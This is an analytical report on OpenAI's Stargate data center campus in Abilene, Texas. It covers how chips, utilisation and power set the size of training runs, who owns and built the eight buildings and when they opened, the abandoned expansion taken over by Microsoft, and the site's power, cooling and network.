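# OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and the training runs it could support

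## How chips and electricity set the size of a training run

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight data center buildings that house Nvidia AI chips. It is the first large site of Stargate, the data center programme that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up with partners to supply its computing. The infrastructure company Crusoe built the campus, the cloud company Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were in operation by November 1, 2026. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the computing power of the full campus at more than 250 times that of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

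The size of a training run is the amount of arithmetic it takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Training totals are so large that people write them in forms like 1e25, which means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute behind the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010. European rules attach extra duties to models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a small open model, calculates that its training took 5.7e22 FLOP and concludes that those duties do not apply.

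By convention, a model's training compute covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes experiments and abandoned attempts. This can make comparisons between models misleading. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

### Three jobs for the same chips

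A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust all the parameters slightly. They repeat this with new text for weeks. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb that the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass takes twice that, so pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

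Serving a model, also called inference, uses only the forward pass. The trained model reads a user's request and produces its answer one token at a time, and its parameters don't change.

Reinforcement learning combines training and serving. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving, and it takes a lot of computing. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's unusually detailed training report, describes a reinforcement learning job that used 4,096 chips only to generate attempts and another 768 to train the model on them.

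All three jobs can share hardware because they consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which these chips do well. Pretraining also needs a very fast network across the whole cluster, because thousands of chips exchange results at every step, while serving can run on many small groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model. A campus with a network good enough for pretraining can therefore do the other jobs too, though it may not be the cheapest place to do them. Microsoft AI got over 40% more output per rack, for the same power, by serving its model on its own chip instead of Nvidia's. At Abilene, Converge Digest reported that training and inference were both already running when Crusoe brought the first two buildings online.

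### The formula

Four numbers, multiplied together, give the size of a run:

run size in FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The formula is standard. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives it in nearly this form, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate training compute for models whose developers disclose only their hardware. Most mistakes in applying it come from the inputs.

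**Number of chips.** Only chips that work together on the same run count. Microsoft AI pretrained its model on 8,192 chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's term "GB200" can mean either a module with two GPUs (the AI chips proper) or just one of those GPUs. The GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 modules and 72 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that industry sources usually mean GPUs, and this section counts GPUs too.

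**Peak FLOP/s per chip** comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For the H100 it is 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's sheets normally list double that because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Frontier training runs mostly don't use sparsity, so the listed figure has to be halved.

**Utilisation** is the share of the chips' peak rate that a training run achieves. It falls below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Meta achieved 41% when it pretrained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s (cited in Patel and Nishball, 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*).

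More recent disclosures are lower. Microsoft AI reached about 20% on its 8,192 GB200s, even after more than twenty separate optimisations. Part of the reason is that a "mixture of experts" model uses only a small fraction of its parameters on any given token, which saves arithmetic but adds a good deal of traffic between chips. Microsoft also gave up some speed so that it could reproduce any run bit for bit. *EngGPT2* reports 21% in pretraining and as little as 8% in a later stage, on older chips. For a mixture-of-experts model on new hardware, 30% to 50% may be too high. OpenAI does not publish its own figure.

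Each day of training has 86,400 seconds. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 is 90 to 165 days. Machines break during runs this long, and some time is lost to restarts and repeated work. Microsoft AI tracks this loss with "goodput", the ideal duration of the run divided by the actual one, and reports 90%, with 51 hours lost. That implies a run of about 510 hours, or three weeks.

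Microsoft's report gives enough detail to test the formula. Its 8,192 chips, running at 2,500 teraFLOP/s each with 20% utilisation for 459 productive hours, would perform about 6.8e24 FLOP. Training 34.7 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, would take about 6.2e24 FLOP. The two estimates are within 10% of each other, though they share almost no inputs.

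### Why 8-bit numbers double the result

A computer can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. An 8-bit number takes half the space in memory, half the time to move, and a smaller circuit to multiply, so a chip with 8-bit support can do about twice as many operations per second. One GB200 GPU peaks at 2,500 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit and about 5,000 in 8-bit. Using the 8-bit figure in the formula, with everything else unchanged, doubles the size of the run. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one FLOP each, even though the 8-bit operation is less precise.

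Real runs gain less than this because utilisation falls as the peak rises. Patel and Nishball looked at benchmark runs of a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s and found utilisation of 54% in 16-bit and 39.5% in 8-bit. Each chip therefore ran at roughly 530 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit and 780 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit, a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

Not all training uses 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs do, but Microsoft AI mixed formats in pretraining and went back to 16-bit for reinforcement learning, where small rounding differences between the chips that generate attempts and the chips that learn from them can destabilise the run. Microsoft AI's 20% utilisation is a share of the 16-bit peak, and would be 10% of the 8-bit peak. A utilisation figure is therefore only usable with the peak it was measured against, and multiplying 40% from a 16-bit run by an 8-bit peak will probably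 overstate the computing speed achieved.

### GPT-4 as a yardstick

GPT-4 is still the usual unit of comparison. OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. An A100 peaks at 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit, so the whole cluster peaked at 7.8e18 FLOP/s. At one-third utilisation, it delivered 2.6e18 FLOP/s. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, that comes to 2.1e25 FLOP. Assuming 90 days and 32% utilisation gives 1.9e25 FLOP, and assuming 100 days and 36% gives 2.4e25, so about 2e25 is a reasonable estimate.

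OpenAI has never confirmed these inputs. They come from Patel and Wong's (2023) *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong said they had gathered their information from many sources. Later figures that seem to agree are often the same estimate in another form. For instance, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) lists 57 million A100-hours for GPT-4, which is exactly 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours, and its source is Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP and marks the estimate as low-precision because it relies on secondhand reporting.

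Epoch AI labels such estimates "speculative", which formally means they could be about 31 times too high or too low. That range looks too wide for GPT-4, at least on the upper side. Even at 100% utilisation, 25,000 A100s could do only 6.7e25 FLOP in 100 days, so if the reported chips and dates are roughly right, the GPT-4 estimate cannot be more than about three times too low.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. Lee used 16-bit rates for both Fairwater and GPT-4 because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 16-bit. The factor of 250 for Abilene seems to compare different precisions. On Epoch AI's current estimate of the campus, the ratio gets that high only if Abilene's peak is measured in 8-bit and the A100s' in 16-bit. With 16-bit for both, it is nearer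 130.

### H100-equivalents

Data centers use chips of different speeds, so analysts compare their computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. A GB200 GPU counts as roughly 2.5 H100e.

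The H100e is based on data-sheet speeds, and the chips' speeds in actual training may not be in the same proportion. At the utilisations above, Microsoft's GB200s each did about 500 teraFLOP/s of useful work and Meta's H100s about 405, a ratio of 1.2, compared with 2.5 on the data sheets. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies were training very different kinds of model. Still, a campus with a million H100e should not be expected to train a model as fast as a million actual H100s would if that many could be made to work together.

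### Two power figures for one site

Companies seldom disclose how many chips a site holds, so outside estimates often start from the site's power, which is easier to find out from permits, company statements, or the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. But a site has two power figures, and confusing them can make the estimated chip count wrong by 40%.

A hypothetical site with 40,000 GB200 GPUs, each drawing up to 1,200 watts, would need up to 48 megawatts (MW) for the GPUs alone. Epoch AI's overhead factors account for the rest of the site's power. Ordinary processors, memory and network links in the servers multiply the power by 1.53, to 73 MW. Switches and management machines outside the servers add another 14%, bringing the IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, to 84 MW. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply that by 1.4, for a facility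 power of 117 MW. Epoch AI lowers this last factor to 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient buildings.

A news story might call this a 117-megawatt data center, and a reader who took that for IT power would think it held 56,000 GPUs instead of 40,000. Announcements often don't specify which figure they mean. OpenAI has disclosed its company-wide computing capacity in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the probability that the company meant IT power at 90%. Both figures describe capacity, the most a site can draw. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

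The hypothetical site's 40,000 GPUs have a combined peak of 1e20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At GPT-4's utilisation of one third, a 95-day run would use about 2.7e26 FLOP, or thirteen times GPT-4's training compute. At the 20% utilisation that Microsoft AI measured on the same type of chip, the run would use less than eight times GPT-4's training compute.

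## Who built the Abilene campus, who owns it and how it opened in stages

OpenAI uses the Abilene campus but does not own its land, buildings or chips. Different companies own these, and each announces progress when its own part is done. Crusoe may report that a building has electricity months before Oracle reports that the chips inside are ready for OpenAI, so published dates for the same building can be far apart and all be correct.

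### From the land to the user

Lancium, an energy technology company, owns the land. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development agency, Lancium came to Abilene in 2021 and brought its site inside the city limits. Lancium prepares the land, connects it to the grid and leases part of it to Crusoe. The grid connection is for 1.2 gigawatts (GW), according to Crusoe (2025), which is also the capacity the companies usually quote for the eight buildings. Pulse 2.0's *Lancium* reports that Lancium borrowed $600 million to develop such sites, starting with Abilene.

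Crusoe designs, builds and runs the buildings. It raised money from Blue Owl Capital, a large asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which advises on and invests in data centers. In October 2024 the three companies announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two buildings, which total about a million square feet. Crusoe (2024) called the arrangement a "forward takeout", meaning that investors commit in advance to take over a project once it is built, so the developer gets its money back and can start on the next one. By May 2025 the venture had grown to $15 billion and covered six more buildings. Crusoe sponsored this second phase together with the two investors (Crusoe, 2025).

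Most of the $15 billion is debt. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports $9.6 billion of loans from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl, for a total of $14.6 billion. Sacra also lists a $7.1 billion construction loan for the second phase, led by JPMorgan. That loan is probably part of the $9.6 billion, since otherwise the venture would have borrowed more than the campus was meant to cost.

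Crusoe could hardly have raised such sums on its own credit, since Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner* estimates its 2024 revenue at $276 million. The lenders presumably relied on the tenant, Oracle, which reportedly holds a 15-year lease. The lease length is somewhat uncertain because it comes from Sacra's profile of Crusoe, which also dates the opening of the first phase eight months too early. Crusoe's October 2024 announcement described the tenant only as a Fortune 100 company.

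Oracle fills the buildings with Nvidia chips, operates them as part of its cloud service and rents the computing power to OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the finished campus at $31.2 billion, about twice the joint venture's budget, and Oracle's chips presumably account for most of the difference. Oracle has borrowed heavily to expand, raising $43 billion of debt for all its projects in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, according to The Next Web. As the tenant, Oracle would normally owe rent even if OpenAI cut back at Abilene, so the loss would probably fall on Oracle before it reached Blue Owl or JPMorgan. The contract terms that divide this risk are not public.

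### A site older than the Stargate venture

The Abilene campus was under construction before the Stargate venture existed. In July 2024, Crusoe announced a 200-megawatt data center on Lancium's land, with plans to expand (Crusoe, 2024). At that time, OpenAI and Microsoft were using the name "Stargate" for a proposed supercomputer that would cost about $100 billion.

OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the investment firm MGX announced the Stargate joint venture at the White House on January 21, 2025. They planned to spend $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion by 2029 on AI infrastructure in the United States. Larry Ellison of Oracle said ten data centers were already under construction in Abilene. OpenAI's campus has ended up with eight, and Microsoft has since taken over a plan for two more next door.

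Stargate had adopted a project that was already under way, and it seems to have put little of its own money into it. The joint venture with Blue Owl paid for the buildings, and Oracle bought the chips. Sacra pointed out that the January announcement did not mention Crusoe. When Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Stargate had not yet raised funds for its $500 billion plan, Oracle had been delivering chips to Abilene for two months.

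Local officials called the larger campus Project Radiance. When the Development Corporation of Abilene announced its approval in March 2025, two months after the White House event, it noted that not all of the companies involved had formally announced the tenants. According to Crusoe (2026), the eight buildings should bring in property tax equal to up to 32% of the property tax revenue Abilene budgeted for 2025.

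OpenAI then applied the Stargate name more widely. It announced five more American sites in September 2025 and has also used the name for projects abroad, including one in the United Arab Emirates. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven sites in the United States. SoftBank is to own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the other five, and several developers are constructing the buildings. All seven are for OpenAI's use, so "Stargate" now means OpenAI's data center programme in general, and a site can belong to it even if the January 2025 joint venture paid for nothing there.

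### How the eight buildings opened

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public record of the campus. It dates each building from when it was fully operational, with its chips installed and ready to use.

| Buildings | Estimated opening | Main evidence for the date | IT power so far | Computing power so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite image | 103 MW | 127,000 H100e |
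| 2 | December 24, 2025 | State filing, satellite image | 206 MW | 255,000 H100e |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | Oracle's post of April 22, satellite image | 412 MW | 509,000 H100e |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | Oracle's earnings call | 618 MW | 764,000 H100e |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | Comparison with building 3 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |

Land clearing for the first two buildings began around the end of May 2024. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the first building's shell was complete by that December. Crusoe started work on the other six buildings in March 2025.

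Crusoe had promised to connect the first two buildings to electricity in the first half of 2025. By its own account it did, with both powered within a year of the start of construction in June 2024 (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle's first racks of chips arrived in June 2025, and filling the halls took months more. On September 30, Crusoe announced that the first phase was running.

The first phase consists of two buildings, but Epoch AI judged that only building 1 opened in September. In a satellite image from four days before the announcement, cars were parked in neat rows outside building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded building 2. Epoch AI also judged that three months was long enough for Oracle to install about 50,000 chips in one building.

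For building 2, it used a filing with the Texas licensing department that gives December 24 as the expected completion date for four data halls and an office. That date is consistent with an image from January 15, 2026, in which building 2 looked as finished as its neighbor. Together with the late September image, this establishes only that the outside work ended between late September and mid-January.

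The evidence for buildings 5 and 6 is much better. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors on September 10, 2026 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. He put their capacity at 618 megawatts, or 75% of the campus, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Crusoe had earlier reported 103 megawatts of IT power for each building, which is exactly one-sixth of that figure, so Magouyrk almost certainly meant IT power. Buildings 5 and 6 may well have opened some weeks before he spoke. In late July, Epoch AI had found buildings 5 to 8 roofed and structurally complete, with work continuing inside.

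### How Epoch AI counted two buildings too early

Epoch AI's dating of buildings 3 and 4 shows how estimates based on satellite images and regulatory filings can go wrong. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four of the eight buildings were already operating, with a facility power of 0.6 GW. It had estimated that buildings 3 and 4 opened around April 1. Both looked complete in a March 24 satellite image, and according to a regulatory filing, building 4 should have been ready by then.

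On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power, equal to about 300 megawatts of facility power, the amount buildings 1 and 2 can draw. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction that day to the estimate published five days earlier, which had been double the corrected figure. Epoch AI moved its estimated date for buildings 3 and 4 to late May and, after reviewing buildings 7 and 8, moved theirs from July to November.

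Satellite images show roofs, vehicles and the chillers that cool the halls, but not whether Oracle has installed the racks inside and switched them on. In the March image, fewer cars stood beside buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two, which suggested that the new pair was not yet in full use. The completion date in a filing is what the builder expected on the day it applied. Both kinds of evidence tend to give dates that are too early, because a finished building can stand partly empty for weeks while trucks bring in the chips.

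The replacement date, May 23, was also partly a guess. Epoch AI set it one month after Oracle's post, and noted that buildings 3 and 4 would then have taken 16 months from land clearing to operation, the same as building 1.

Statements from June 2026 conflict on whether that was right. On June 9, Crusoe (2026) still described two buildings as operational and six as under construction. Converge Digest reported that Oracle said the same month that it had delivered 42% of the campus's capacity. That is equivalent to about 3.4 of the eight buildings.

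Oracle's June statement can be checked against its later figures for chip deliveries. Magouyrk said in September that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in its first fiscal quarter, which runs from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. Deliveries from March to May therefore came to about 69,000. If the first two buildings already held 50,000 each, the total at the end of May was about 169,000, which is 42% of the 400,000 that eight such buildings would hold and almost exactly matches the June statement.

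By these numbers, buildings 3 and 4 together were about 70% full at the end of May. At the summer's rate of delivery, Oracle would have filled them in roughly three more weeks, so Epoch AI's revised date was about a month too early. Crusoe's June statement may have repeated an older description, or counted only the buildings where all work had ended.

### The last two buildings and the original target

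Epoch AI estimated when buildings 7 and 8 would open by comparing construction progress across buildings. On March 24, 2026, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had in September 2025. Building 3 opened about seven months later, in April, so Epoch AI expected building 8 to open by early November.

But Epoch AI had withdrawn the April opening date. It now records building 3 as opening in late May, eight months after the September image. With that gap, the same comparison gives a late November opening for building 8.

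Oracle's plans point to about the same time. In June it expected to deliver another 35% of the campus within 90 days and the rest in the following fiscal quarter, which ended on November 30. It nearly met the first target, which would have raised the total from 42% to 77%, and reported 75% in September. At its summer pace, Oracle would have delivered the last 100,000 chips in about ten weeks.

All eight buildings were therefore probably operating by early December 2026, though neither Oracle nor Crusoe appears to have confirmed it. Oracle gave no date for the last two on its September call. Its next quarterly results, which normally come in December, may confirm whether they are running. The largest capacity a company has confirmed is still the September total of six buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that those six hold about 764,000 H100e, three quarters of the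 figure for the full campus.

In May 2025 Crusoe expected to energize the six buildings of the second phase in mid-2026. According to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, Crusoe still gave mid-2026 as the date for the whole campus when it raised the frame of the eighth building later in 2025. By late March 2026 it had moved the date to the end of the year.

The delay from mid-2026 to November is about five months, but part of that is because Crusoe's target was for electricity and Epoch AI's dates are for working chips. Building 1 took about three months to go from its first racks to full operation. If the last buildings had received power on time in June, they would probably not have been full before September, so the real delay may be nearer two months. Even with the delay, Crusoe and Oracle took only about two and a half years to turn cleared land into a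 campus of roughly a million H100e.

### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

In November 2025, while Crusoe was finishing the eight buildings, land clearing began for two more beside them. OpenAI and Oracle had been negotiating to take the new buildings, but Bloomberg reported on March 6, 2026, that the two companies had dropped the plan, and Reuters followed. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes what happened next.

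Reports differ on how much capacity OpenAI gave up. Most put the expansion at about 600 megawatts, which would have taken the campus towards 2 GW. Epoch AI gives the planned total as 2.1 GW, which implies an extra 900 megawatts. The two figures may well describe the same buildings, one measuring IT power and the other facility power. The expansion Microsoft later took on has 672 megawatts of IT power and a 900-megawatt power plant.

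Tom's Hardware lists several reported reasons for not expanding the campus further, including failed financing talks and a winter outage that took several of the existing buildings offline for days. The Information reported that the "real reason" was electricity, because the expansion site would not have power for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. OpenAI would have been committing to Blackwell chips, the generation in the first eight buildings, which would have been out of date by the time they could be switched on. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's compute expansion, said only that the company had considered expanding Abilene further and had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

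The argument about electricity explains why OpenAI would not want Blackwell chips on that site, but not why it could not have waited and installed Rubin chips there, as Epoch AI expects Microsoft to do. Financing, or better terms at another location, must also have mattered. None of the companies has explained the decision in enough detail to say how much.

On March 9 Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" and said it was working in lockstep with Crusoe. It also said two buildings were fully operational and it had completed the leasing for its wider agreement with OpenAI, which covers 4.5 GW across several states. Tom's Hardware observed that none of this addressed whether the companies had dropped the expansion lease. Ed Ludlow of Bloomberg replied that they had, and that the 4.5 GW agreement remained on track. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI and Oracle had never finalized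 the expansion lease and it was separate from the campus then under construction.

Oracle posted again the next day to say that Abilene was on schedule and that any claim of a delay to the planned capacity was inaccurate. It had reason to be firm in public, since shareholders were suing it over its disclosures about data center spending and it had more than $100 billion of debt. A fake screenshot of an insider's post that seemed to confirm the cancellation also circulated that week. Less than three weeks after Oracle's post, Crusoe gave the end of 2026 as the completion date.

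Crusoe now needed a tenant. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, so that chips from Nvidia's rival AMD would not be installed there. No deal with Meta followed. On March 27, Crusoe announced that it would build the site for Microsoft. The plan was for two buildings, each with 336 megawatts of IT power, with the first to be energized in mid-2027.

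Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the two buildings will open in September and November 2027. Those dates come from regulatory filings, and similar filings gave too early a date for building 4 of the original campus.

### What the change did to the largest possible run

Other things being equal, a site with twice the H100e can support a training run twice as large. OpenAI is now limited at Abilene to the 1,019,000 H100e in the eight buildings. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's two buildings will hold 1,481,000 H100e. If OpenAI had kept those two buildings and filled them with the same chips, it would have had 2.5 million H100e in one place, about two and a half times its current limit there.

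If it had instead installed 600 megawatts of Blackwell chips, at the same computing power per megawatt as the existing campus, the total would have been about 1.8 million H100e.

These are upper limits. Crusoe designed the eight buildings to share a single network, so one training run can in principle use all of them. OpenAI would have had to extend that network to the new buildings. With Rubin chips, it would also have had to split each run between two generations of hardware, and the slower chips would have held back the faster ones unless engineers divided the work unevenly.

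The decision did not affect the training runs OpenAI could do at Abilene in 2026, because the extra buildings could not have opened before the second half of 2027. It matters from late 2027, when OpenAI will depend on other sites for any run too large for the present campus. The nearest is just across the county line, in Shackelford County.

Microsoft is due to have the larger cluster in Abilene by the end of 2027. Its two buildings should have 45% more computing power than OpenAI's eight while drawing 18% less IT power, because its chips will be a generation newer.

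## Power, cooling and chips on the Abilene campus

Two substations connect the campus to the Texas grid and lower the voltage from the transmission lines. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the contractor's page on the project, lists one of 200 MW at 138 kilovolts and one of 1 GW at 345 kilovolts. Together they add up to the 1.2 GW the companies quote for the whole site. Transformers lower the voltage again for each building, and power supplies in the racks convert the power to direct current for the chips.

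According to Epoch AI, the smaller substation dates from 2022 and was expanded in 2024. The larger one was unfinished when the first building opened in September 2025. It looked nearly finished in January 2026 and complete in a satellite image from late July.

### Wind, gas and the grid

Crusoe has said that the campus draws mainly on the region's renewable energy, through a direct connection to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. Robb's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* lists solar panels and batteries on the campus and a link to a wind farm among the sources. It is hard to say how much of the supply is wind, because a grid connection delivers power from whatever plants are running at the time, and West Texas wind varies while a data center draws power day and night.

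The campus also has its own gas plant. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* puts the plant's capacity at 360 MW, based on permit documents, and dates its construction from December 2024 to January 2026. A notice from the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, lists five GE turbines of 34.1 MW each, a little under half of the total. The rest comes from turbines made by Solar, a Caterpillar company. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the plant, said in Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants* that she learned of the data center only after construction had begun.

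Accounts of the plant's purpose differ. Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines were only for backup, but KEYT's version of the story notes that their permit allows continuous use. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports that the builders added the plant because the 200 MW substation could not supply the project. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have been the main supply at first and would become backup once the full grid connection was ready.

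The capacity figures support Cleanview's version. The first two buildings can draw about 300 MW with cooling included, although Epoch AI considers the 200 MW substation enough for them. At the typical 60% to 80% of capacity, they would average 180 to 240 MW, so the substation would often have been near or over its limit. By September 2026, six buildings could draw about 900 MW. The 200 MW substation and the gas plant can together supply 560 MW, so the large substation was almost certainly carrying most of the load by then, which would be consistent with Crusoe's description of the turbines as backup.

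The campus owners' association has also applied to run the five GE turbines on diesel for up to 200 hours (about eight days) in any 12 months. This would make sense as a backup in case the gas supply is interrupted.

Cleanview suggests that the campus could end up with more than 1 GW of gas power. Crusoe has ordered 29 GE turbines, totaling nearly 1 GW, and Cleanview points out that these and the Solar turbines would together roughly match the site's 1.2 GW. But Crusoe did not say where the GE turbines would go, and some may be for the 900 MW plant that is to supply Microsoft's buildings next door.

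A training run can also strain the grid because tens of thousands of GPUs start and stop work together, which changes the demand for power suddenly. Engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies mention in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) that they have to ramp up large jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing the grid. One of their jobs used 75,000 GPUs, which would draw some 150 MW at about 2 kW each.

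### Cooling and the winter outage

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A full rack at Abilene can give off about 130 kW, far too much for fans alone to remove. EnergyCapital HTX reported that the original project announcement called for direct-to-chip liquid cooling or radiators on the backs of the racks, with air cooling as an option. In direct-to-chip systems, pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the processors. The warmed liquid passes its heat to a building-wide water loop, and chillers outside release that heat into the air.

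The cooling loop is closed, so the same water keeps circulating. Many data centers instead let water evaporate, which takes less electricity but uses water continuously. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the first fill at about two Olympic swimming pools per building. OpenAI expects the whole cooling system to use about as much water a year as four average households once all eight buildings are running. That figure excludes any water that power plants use to generate the campus's electricity.

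The cooling equipment caused the worst failure yet reported at the site. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, citing Bloomberg, reports that extreme winter weather affected the liquid cooling equipment, causing an outage of several days that damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. Tom's Hardware says "several buildings" went offline, but only two were operating that winter, so the outage probably hit both.

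The companies do not seem to have explained which parts failed. Water in outdoor pipes and chillers can freeze, and chips that lose their coolant have to shut down almost at once, even if they still have power, so backup turbines would not have helped if the fault was in the cooling. If both buildings were full, they held about 100,000 GPUs, and OpenAI lost 2.4 million GPU-hours for each day offline.

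### How 1.2 GW of supply becomes 824 MW for computers

The eight buildings have 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW in total. The 1.2 GW grid connection, which has to cover their full facility power, is 1.46 times that total. Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.4 to estimate peak facility power, which would put Abilene's peak draw at about 1,150 MW and leave about 50 MW to spare.

Chillers that don't evaporate water need a lot of electricity on hot days, which are common in Texas, so a factor of 1.4 or more is believable. On a cool day the campus should need much less electricity for the same amount of computing.

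The 200 MW often quoted for the first phase is likewise IT power, although it is also the capacity of the smaller substation.

### Inside a rack

The computers come in GB200 NVL72 racks. Each rack has 18 trays, and each tray holds four Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs that manage the work. A building with 50,000 GPUs needs about 700 racks, and the campus needs about 5,600.

Nvidia's NVLink connections join all 72 GPUs in a rack, so each can read another's memory at high speed. Nvidia specifies 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, counting both directions. The network between racks gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second in each direction, or 0.2 terabytes per second in total, which is one-ninth of the NVLink speed.

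The difference matters because a large model does not fit on one GPU. A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up a terabyte, several times the memory of a single Blackwell chip, and training needs extra space for intermediate results. Engineers spread the model over many GPUs, which exchange partial results many times during every training step. They try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a rack. In older Nvidia servers, fast links connected only eight GPUs, so more of this traffic had to cross the slower network.

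### One network across eight buildings

The eight buildings are to share what Converge Digest calls "a single integrated fabric", a network of switches through which any GPU can send data directly to any other. Without this shared network, OpenAI could still use all eight buildings, but only for separate jobs.

A common way to use such a network is to give each group of racks its own copy of the model and its own share of the training text. At the end of every step, the groups combine their adjustments to the model so that all the copies stay identical. If the groups are in different buildings, the adjustments have to travel between buildings at each step, and no group can get far ahead of the slowest.

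Oracle (2025) sells the network design as Zettascale10 and says the Abilene cluster is built on it. Zettascale10 clusters sit within a two-kilometer radius, and fiber-optic links join the buildings (Oracle, *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron*). Light takes about five microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, so a signal could take up to 20 microseconds to cross the largest permitted site. Araujo and colleagues measured 5 to 6.5 microseconds for a tiny message between two GPU servers on one of their clusters. Distance can therefore add more delay than the switches do, but this matters little for large transfers that run while the chips are computing.

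Oracle also advertises up to 800,000 GPUs and 16 zettaFLOP/s (1.6e22 operations per second) for Zettascale10. Those are product targets, and Abilene has about half as many GPUs. The advertised speed equals 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which is Nvidia's figure for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. A GB200 GPU runs at a quarter of that speed in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, so Abilene's total on that basis is about 2 zettaFLOP/s.

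OpenAI has published much more about how the network works in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), which describes MRC, a protocol it developed with Microsoft and several chip companies and uses at Abilene. Oracle's and OpenAI's descriptions overlap enough that they are probably about the same network, with Oracle naming the product and OpenAI naming the protocol that runs on it.

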